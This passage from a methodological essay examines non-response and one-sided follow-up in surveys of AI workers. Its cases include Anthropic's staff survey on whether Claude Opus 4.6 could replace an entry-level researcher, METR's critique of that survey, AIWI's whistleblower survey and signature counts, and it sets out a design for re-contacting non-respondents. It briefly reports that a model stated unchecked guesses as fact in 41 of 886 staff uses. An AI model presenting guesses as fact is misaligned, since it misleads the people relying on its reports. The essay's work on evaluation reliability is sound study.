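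Tokens also protect people only if the software works as promised, which staff cannot easily check. A personal link looks like a way to track them, and those who most fear retaliation may be the most likely to distrust it. The list of unused codes is itself sensitive because it names everyone who declined to answer questions about their employer. An outside organisation should therefore hold the list and delete it after the re-contact.

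An older method from postal surveys avoids personal links. Everyone gets the same anonymous questionnaire and a separate postcard with their name on it, to send back when they finish. The online equivalent is a second web page where people confirm that they have answered. Some will confirm without answering to stop the reminders, but comparing the totals can reveal this. If 200 people confirm and only 180 questionnaires arrive, at least 20 confirmations are false.

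### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic surveyed staff in early 2026 and could see who gave each answer. Its safety policy requires extra precautions for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer rule it out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the decision about whether it had the ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

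The main question was whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools and software around the model would turn it into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Elsewhere, the same system card gives the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, says that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

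One of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told outside reviewers that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In survey terms, this is item non-response, which Anthropic filled in with a single assumed value. The worst-case bounds are 0 and 1 out of 16, or 0% and 6%, so the assumption changes the figure only slightly, but it strengthens the claim from "nobody who answered" to "nobody".

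Survey results also depend on who is included. Anthropic says that it deliberately included staff from general research channels and maintenance roles, whereas earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models. The median participant estimated that Opus 4.6 made them 100% more productive, which Anthropic describes as more modest than the earlier estimates. Anthropic does not say how many people it invited, so the response rate is unknown. Even if the 16 participants had been a random sample and had all said no, up to about a fifth of the technical staff could have disagreed (95% interval 0–21%).

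### METR's review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this part of the Risk Report and published two versions of its review in May 2026. The original lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), omits that criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR suggested saying that one participant did not directly answer and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

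METR's more serious objection is to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. If all 16 had believed 45%, the survey would still have produced 0 of 16, even though the company would have had a nearly even chance of crossing its own threshold. The result is therefore a very weak basis for calling the risk "very low". METR also doubts, based on its trials with software developers, that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

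Several features of the survey could have nudged people towards "unlikely". Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and it opened with a statement that the answers were a main input for ruling the higher risk level, ASL-4, in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR calls these features minor issues, along with the small sample and the selective follow-up. It thinks people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure here, but had only summaries of the conversations.

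METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asks Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and report what access each participant had to the model and for how long. Access details matter because, according to the Risk Report, some participants' experience was with earlier versions of the model.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but removed nothing. Because of that veto right, METR's criticisms are more informative and its agreement deserves slightly less weight.

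### How re-asking only one side changes the result

Following up only the people who gave one answer will usually lower the number who give it, even if the interviewer is neutral. Suppose six of 16 staff are sure that the model cannot replace a researcher, and the other ten think the chance is almost exactly 50%. On any given day, each of the ten is equally likely to tick "likely" or "unlikely", so about five tick "likely". If a colleague asks those five again, on average only two or three will repeat their answer, so the total halves even though nobody has changed their mind. If the colleague had asked all ten again, about five would have said "likely", as before.

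Misreading the question has a similar effect. Suppose 20 of 100 staff believe the threshold has been met, and 15% of people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. The survey then counts 29 believers, made up of 17 of the 20 actual believers and 12 of the 80 others. Careful conversations with these 29 identify the 12 mistakes and leave 17. But three believers ticked "unlikely" by mistake, and nobody asks them again. The corrected figure of 17% is below the true 20% because the follow-up removed errors in only one direction.

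In general, let *t* be the true share who believe the threshold has been met and *e* the share of people who misread the question. The first answers give *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*, which differs from the truth by

*e*(1 − 2*t*)

A perfect one-sided follow-up leaves *t*(1 − *e*), which is too low by

*te*

The second error is smaller than the first if *t* is below one third. In the example, the follow-up reduced the error from nine points to three. If half of the staff had been believers, the mistakes on each side would have cancelled out and the first answers would have given the correct figure of 50%. The follow-up would then have lowered it to 42.5%. One-sided follow-up can therefore improve an estimate, but under these assumptions the result is always too low. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high if the survey is meant to warn a company that a model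 has become too capable.

These mechanisms do not easily explain Anthropic's whole result. If all five people had been evenly torn between the two answers, the chance of all five switching to "unlikely" would have been one in 32, or one in 16 for the four who gave a direct answer. If several staff had firmly believed that the model met the threshold, at least one would probably have repeated that answer. Confusion about the question is a better explanation, and the conflicting answers support it. But a question that confused up to five people in one direction may also have confused some of the other 11, and Anthropic does not report asking them.

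The remedy is to choose whom to re-contact regardless of which side they took. Anthropic could have contacted all 16 with little extra work. In a larger survey, it could contact a random sample from each side, or everyone whose answers conflict. The last group would also include someone who claims a sevenfold gain in productivity but says the model is far from replacing a junior colleague. Publishing both the first and final answers would show how much the follow-up changed them.

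### What Anthropic's later system cards report

Anthropic published its next survey in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company reports the first answers of 18 staff and says it held no clarifying conversations this time. The table compares the two surveys.

| | Opus 4.6, first answers | Opus 4.6, after follow-up | Mythos Preview, first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already a replacement | 2 | 0 | 1 |
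| Likely within three months (for Mythos Preview, a 50% chance) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first answers were almost the same, at 31% in February and 28% in April. But the headline figure rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18 because the follow-up changed, and that rise is just large enough to be statistically significant by a common test. Anthropic suspects that follow-up conversations would have lowered the April figure too. That may be right, but the February follow-up is poor evidence for it, because it could only lower the figure.

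Anthropic based its judgement on Mythos Preview mainly on its own daily use of the model, and did the same for its next frontier model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, also relies on trends in test scores and on unpublished measures of how much AI speeds up research. To illustrate the model's weaknesses, Anthropic drew on a sample of 886 everyday uses by staff. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. Neither that card nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists a staff survey in its table of contents.

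Usage records have an advantage over questionnaires because they include people who ignore surveys. They can show how often a model makes mistakes, but not whether the people working with it expect it to replace them by the summer.

### An anonymous survey across six companies

AIWI's own survey is at the opposite extreme from Anthropic's. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, and how their company deals with concerns. The core questions take five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI says it records no IP addresses, and every question is optional, including which company a person works for. Respondents can leave contact details, which AIWI stores separately from their answers. AIWI has promised to report the findings.

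With this design, AIWI cannot re-contact non-respondents, because it has no list of the people it invited and no record of who has answered. It can write to people who left contact details, but they are respondents. It also cannot calculate a response rate, so nobody can work out worst-case bounds for the staff of the six companies.

The survey's topic likely affects who responds. Someone who has tried to report a problem has a strong reason to take part, and someone with nothing to report may not bother. But the people with the most serious concerns may be too frightened to answer even an anonymous form. The survey's percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

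When many staff don't respond to a survey, the number who gave a particular answer would be more useful than the percentage. Suppose 300 employees respond and 60% say they know of a safety concern that they are afraid to raise. If their answers are genuine, at least 180 employees are in this position, which could be reason enough for a regulator to act, although the share among all staff could be higher or lower than 60%.

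AIWI must verify that answers are genuine without knowing who sent them. It controls where it recruits, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It also monitors "metadata on survey completion", although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same web page. The monitoring may be harmless, but frightened employees are likely to notice the contradiction. Tokens would prevent outsiders from answering and insiders from answering twice, but AIWI would need a list of staff to issue them.

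AIWI could still learn something about reluctant people by running a second round and asking each participant whether they had seen and ignored the first. Answers from those who had would be a rough substitute for answers from re-contacted non-respondents. If they reported far fewer concerns than the first group, the original percentage would probably be too high. The comparison would depend on people remembering correctly, and AIWI would learn nothing about those who ignored both rounds.

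### When whole companies decline

The Future of Life Institute surveys companies instead of individuals. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it sent nine AI companies 34 questions, 16 about whistleblowing policies and the rest about safety testing, models used inside the company, and safety practices and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

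The response rate of 56% is far higher than in any of the surveys of AI researchers, but the companies that replied clearly differ from those that did not. The Future of Life Institute graded all nine companies, using public documents as well as the questionnaire. The five that replied have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83 on a scale that runs up to 4.3, while the other four average 0.58. A description of the industry based on the questionnaire alone would therefore cover only the companies with higher grades.

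Part of that gap is circular, because replying is one of the 37 indicators that the reviewers grade. Companies that reply can also give the reviewers evidence of good practice that silent companies do not. The gap may therefore overstate how much less safe the four silent companies are. But a single indicator is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in the average.

Imputation is of little use when a survey covers only nine companies. An analyst could fill in xAI's answers from those of the most similar company, but five replies are too few to establish statistically which company that is. It is more honest to report bounds. If all five companies that responded had a certain whistleblower protection, the share among the nine would be between 56% and 100%.

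The institute can easily re-contact non-respondents because it knows exactly which four companies to write to. But each company has probably seen the request and decided that answering would do it more harm than good, and a reminder does not change that. Grading companies on participation gives them slightly more reason to reply, because silence lowers their grade, but it also encourages them to give whatever answers earn a good grade. Even a complete set of replies would contain only official positions, which may differ from what the companies' staff would say.

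### Counting signatures

In July 2026, staff at several of these companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Just after publication, Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed. By September, Fortune (2026) put the number of signatories at more than 1,300.

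That is many more people than any staff survey described here has reached, but a statement counts only supporters, while a survey invites a defined group and records disagreement too. The people who did not sign include opponents, people who never saw the statement, people who were afraid to sign, and people who thought it too weak. If the companies had 10,000 eligible staff, 1,300 signatures would mean that between 13% and 100% supported the statement. If they had 20,000, the range would be 6.5% to 100%.

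The statement does not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The number of signatories is therefore not comparable with the share of researchers who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

Comparing companies by their number of signatures would also be misleading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Employees take little risk by signing a statement that their own leaders have endorsed, and some may feel they ought to. At a company whose leaders oppose it, employees with the same opinions could sign in far smaller numbers. A company running a token survey could still check whether signatories were more likely to respond than their colleagues, as with the 2023 letters, because that comparison needs only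 the file of names and used codes.

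## Designing a re-contact round for AI researchers

A re-contact round has to follow soon after the survey it is meant to correct. If AI Impacts wrote today to the researchers who did not answer its 2023 survey, they would give their current opinions, which are a poor guide to what they thought then. The team therefore needs to plan the round before a new survey opens and start it within weeks of the survey closing. It draws a random sample of the non-respondents, tries harder to reach them than it did the first time, asks two or three questions in one fixed wording, and records every contact.

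### Putting more effort into fewer people

In the 2023 survey, 15,681 people with working email addresses gave no answers. A small team could not phone them all, but it could write personally to 1,200 of them and phone those who do not reply. If the team picks the 1,200 at random, each represents about 13 non-respondents.

A Dutch election survey is a good example of persistent follow-up with non-respondents. After the 1998 election, a researcher named Voogt drew 995 people at random from the electoral register of Zaanstad, which showed who had actually voted (Cobben, 2009, *Nonresponse in sample surveys*). People who refused the survey could answer just two questions instead, by telephone or on paper. Interviewers then visited the homes of those who refused even that.

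| | People | Voted |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the full survey | 508 | 85.4% |
| Answered two questions | 196 | 66.3% |
| Answered after a home visit | 224 | 55.8% |
| Never answered | 67 | 53.7% |

True turnout in the sample was 72.9%. If the people who answered two questions stand in for everyone who refused the full survey, the turnout estimate falls from 85.4% to 76.1%, which removes about three quarters of the error. If the people visited at home stand in for those who never answered, the estimate falls to 73.0%. The American election follow-up did far worse with late respondents, but about half of its sample never answered, compared with 7% in Zaanstad.

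AI researchers live all over the world, so home visits are impractical. But a team could follow a personal email with a phone call, then look for the remaining non-respondents at the conferences where they publish.

### Evidence for short follow-up forms

*Exploring and reducing the nonresponse bias by asking the basic question* (Kersten and Bethlehem, 1984) introduced the approach that Voogt used. It relies on the observation that people who refuse a survey will often answer its one or two most important questions.

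The European Social Survey, which interviews people about their attitudes, has followed up non-respondents in several countries. Matsuo, Billiet and colleagues describe follow-ups in Belgium and Norway in *Measurement and adjustment of non-response bias based on non-response surveys* (2010). Vandenplas, Joye and colleagues report four follow-ups in Switzerland, two of them for the European Social Survey, in *Identifying pertinent variables for non-response follow-up surveys* (2015). Cobben describes a 2005 experiment in which Statistics Netherlands re-contacted households that had not responded to its Labour Force Survey, offering some a short form and others the full interview.

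| Follow-up | What people received | Non-respondents who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Seven questions at the door, immediately after refusing | 44% (refusers only) |
| Norway | Fifteen questions by post months later, then online or by phone, unpaid | 30% |
| Switzerland | Short paper form with 10 francs enclosed, then a reminder | 46–56% |
| Netherlands, short form | One to three minutes of questions by phone, post or web | 40% |
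| Netherlands, full interview | A visit from one of the best interviewers, who could offer gift vouchers | 43% |

In Switzerland, about half of the people who had refused an interview of more than an hour filled in the short form, so many refusals are not final. A one-page version did no better than a two-page one, so cutting a form from three questions to one may gain little.

An email to AI researchers will probably do worse than these follow-ups. The Dutch short form got answers from 55% of the households contacted by phone, but only 23% of those contacted by post with a web option. Even in a fresh sample, with no earlier refusals, only 25% replied by post or web. It is safer to plan for a yield of 15%, close to that of the Finnish letter.

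The Dutch experiment also counts against relying on a short form without a strong effort to reach people. Households that gave the full interview resembled those still missing, while households that answered the short form were more like the original respondents. Cobben attributes this to the design, because households without a listed phone number got little encouragement and seldom replied.

For AI researchers, the form could contain three questions:

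- How likely are good and bad long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence? Everyone received this question in 2023. The form should keep its definition and all five outcomes, because asking only about the "extremely bad" one could change the answers.
- By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines? Asking for probabilities by fixed years gave a date twice as far away in 2023, so the team should use one version and compare the new answers only with first-round answers to that version.
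- Did you notice the earlier invitation, and if so, why did you not answer? This helps to separate busy people from objectors.

The contact record should include the date, sender, method, payment offered and result of every attempt in both rounds, and should distinguish emails that bounced from those that got no reply. Li and colleagues needed such records to separate first-contact from second-contact respondents. An analyst who assumes stable resistance should apply that assumption to the first invitation and its reminders, not to the re-contact, which deliberately changes the approach.

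### How many people to approach

Suppose 40% of 2,800 first-round respondents give at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the team wants to detect whether the share among non-respondents is only 30%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the gap is real. The number of re-contact answers, *n*, must then satisfy

(0.40 − 0.30)² = 7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 / 2,800 + 0.30 × 0.70 / *n*)

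The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Solving for *n* gives 177, or about 180 answers. At a yield of 15%, the team has to approach about 1,200 people.

The table applies the same formula to two other differences. One is a fall from 58% to just under 49% in the share giving at least a 5% chance, which would be enough to push the published median below 5%.

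| Difference to detect | Answers needed | People approached at a 15% yield | People approached at a 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 30% | 180 | 1,200 | 360 |
| 58% to just under 49% | 240 | 1,600 | 480 |
| 40% to 35% | 980 | 6,500 | 2,000 |

If 15% of the frame answered the first round and the 180 re-contact respondents are typical of the rest, the adjusted estimate is

0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 30 = 31.5%

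The standard error of the 30% is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 180), or 3.4 points. Multiplying by 0.85 gives a standard error of 2.9 points for the whole estimate, since the first round adds almost no error. The 95% interval runs from about 26% to 37%.

If the re-contact respondents are not typical, and only 20% of the people who ignore both rounds hold this view, the true share for the frame is about 24% and the estimate is 7 points too high. Approaching 12,000 people instead of 1,200 would narrow the interval to between 30% and 33%, which would make the team more confident in an estimate that is still 7 points too high.

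Getting a larger share of the sample to answer helps more. If half of a sample of 360 answered, the team would have the same 180 answers, but the same 10-point gap would cause an error of only about 4 points, because fewer people's answers would be missing. Extra effort could still fail if it persuaded only busy people and not the objectors.

### Telling changed minds from different people

Kopra and colleagues could largely ignore the two to five months between their rounds because they did not expect changes in smoking or drinking habits to alter the results much. Opinions about AI can change faster. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In the 2023 survey, about fourteen months later, that date was 2047. Yet the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so an analyst cannot assume a steady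 trend and subtract it.

Views on risk may also shift if the re-contact comes several months after the original survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell by 10 percentage points. Drop-outs may explain part of that fall, but a real change of that size would be as large as the gap in the sample-size example. Such a shift could look like a difference between respondents and non-respondents, or hide a real one.

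Sending the same short form to a random sample of first-round respondents at the same time lets the analyst correct for changes in views between rounds. Suppose 15% of the frame responded in the first round and 40% of them were worried, while 36% of re-contact respondents are worried three months later. The gap appears to be 4 points, but if the share among the re-asked respondents has risen from 40% to 46%, the gap at the time of the re-contact is 10 points. Assuming that the share of non-respondents who were worried also rose by 6 points, it would have been 30% in the first round. The first-round estimate for the whole frame is then 31.5%, instead of the 36.6% the analyst would get by ignoring the change.

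This assumption can fail, since the same news might alarm one group but not the other. It is still better than assuming that nobody changed their mind. Cobben writes that Statistics Netherlands should ideally have given its short form to earlier respondents too, but the agency did not want to disturb the regular survey.

Most people who have answered once will probably answer again. In the Swiss follow-ups, 80–90% of the re-asked respondents did, as did 61% in Norway. The analyst should compare each person's new answer with their earlier one, so that people who drop out distort the measured change only if their views changed differently from those of the people who stayed. This requires a reliable way to link the two answers. Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 of their 84 repeat respondents to their earlier answers.

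Measuring the change adds uncertainty. In Switzerland, people's earlier and later answers about their interest in politics correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. If the correlation is 0.6, the team would get the same 80% power from 600 re-asked respondents and about 240 re-contact answers as from the 180 answers in the simpler calculation. At a 15% yield, the team would have to approach 1,600 non-respondents. Paying all 840 people $50 each would cost $42,000.

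A shorter gap between rounds leaves less time for views to change, but it makes people more likely to remember and repeat their earlier answers. Vandenplas and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend a short gap.

### Changes of format and sponsor

People may answer differently because the questions arrive in a different form. When the Swiss teams re-asked respondents, more than half of the attitude questions did not give comparable results in the original interview and the follow-up. Answers to factual questions about education or work hardly changed. Vandenplas and colleagues attribute most of the shifts to the interviewer's presence, which may have led people to give more acceptable answers about subjects such as immigration. They advise follow-up teams to keep the original wording and never to reverse an answer scale.

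AI researchers fill in the first survey privately on a website. If a caller reads the questions aloud to those who didn't respond, some may give a more moderate number than they would have typed, so the caller should only persuade them to take part and send a link to the web form.

Whether to use a new sponsor is harder to decide. Researchers who distrust AI Impacts are the most important people to reach in a re-contact round, and they might respond to a university department with no position on AI risk. But the sponsor's name could also influence people's answers. AI Impacts' comparison of logos covered only response rates, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

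The team could randomly assign each non-respondent and each re-asked respondent to one of two sponsors. If the re-asked respondents' answers change by the same amount under both sponsors, the sponsor probably has little effect on answers. With 300 people per sponsor, the margin of error on that comparison would be about 7 points, so the team could detect only a large effect. The team must also be honest in the invitation about who will receive the data, because hiding AI Impacts behind another name would mislead the people most likely to object.

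The team can use original respondents who are surveyed again to correct for changes in format and sponsor, but only if it treats them exactly like the non-respondents. If it phones non-respondents and pays them $100, but emails the original respondents without offering payment, it cannot tell how the calls and payments affected the answers.

### Refusals, consent and privacy

A researcher who ignored the 2023 survey could have received an announcement, an invitation and four reminders. Further messages can become harassment, particularly if they come from someone senior in a small field. The team should set a limit in advance, such as two emails and one call, and let people opt out permanently with one click.

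AI survey teams should not re-contact anyone who has asked for no further contact, even though this removes some of the objectors from the sample. They can still re-contact someone who has ignored six emails, since that person may never have read them. The Swiss teams left out people who had asked for no further contact, and the Norwegian follow-up did not contact firm refusers. The team should report how many people it left out, and the analyst should count them as final non-respondents when calculating bounds.

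A team can still learn something from people who opt out without contacting them again. The Belgian interviewers offered their seven questions as soon as a person refused. An online survey could include one optional question about risk on the page that confirms the opt-out. The question should appear only after the person has declined, because Dutch studies cited by Cobben found that interviewers put less effort into the full survey when they could offer a short form right away.

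The team has to get consent in the first round to question respondents again. The invitation should say that the team may contact a random sample of them again, that it will keep their names linked to their answers until then, and when it will delete that link. If the team promises complete anonymity, it can't write to people about their earlier answers without breaking that promise. For staff at AI companies, who have more to lose, a separate file of tokens is safer, but the team then can't compare each person's old and new answers.

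Non-respondents have not consented to anything, but Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 589 of them. The University of Bonn's ethics committee approved the project. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, facts about an identifiable person are personal data even if they are publicly available online. The regulation gives stronger protection to data that reveal political opinions, which might include a list of who signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

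The team should therefore collect only the background data it has a use for. Citation counts, for example, have hardly predicted opinions so far, so the team has little reason to look them up for someone who never replied. It should store the data separately from names, publish only totals for large groups, and delete the individual records when the analysis is complete.

### Which results to publish side by side

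An AI survey should publish its estimates under different assumptions side by side, as Kopra and colleagues did. The table uses the invented example with 240 re-contact answers and 600 re-asked respondents, plus an assumed one-point rise in the first-round figure from weighting by background data.

| Estimate | Assumption | Share worried |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | Respondents represent everyone | 40% |
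| Weighted by background data | Respondents represent non-respondents with the same background | 41% |
| Re-contact | Re-contact respondents represent everyone who ignored the first round | 31.5% (26–37%) |
| Worst-case bounds | None about the missing answers | 10–82% |

If the team also uses multiple imputation, it should publish the simple re-contact estimate next to the imputed one. In the 2012 Finnish survey, the imputation model accounted for more than half of the correction to men's smoking, which readers could not have seen from the final figure. The team should also give a separate row and interval to each result that depends on stable resistance or a randomised payment.

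Averages can hide differences between the groups. In a 2008 Swiss survey, respondents were more likely than people in the follow-up to be very interested in politics, but also slightly more likely to have no interest at all. The exact figures are doubtful because the sample sizes printed for this comparison match those of the re-asked respondents. For AI risk, the team should publish each group's mean and median, and the share that answered 0%, at least 5%, at least 10% and at least 50%.

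With this many possible estimates, a team could be tempted to emphasise the one it likes best. Grace and colleagues registered their 2023 survey and analysis plan in advance. A re-contact team should do the same, naming its main estimate before it sees any answers. It should also publish how many people answered, refused or could not be reached at each contact.
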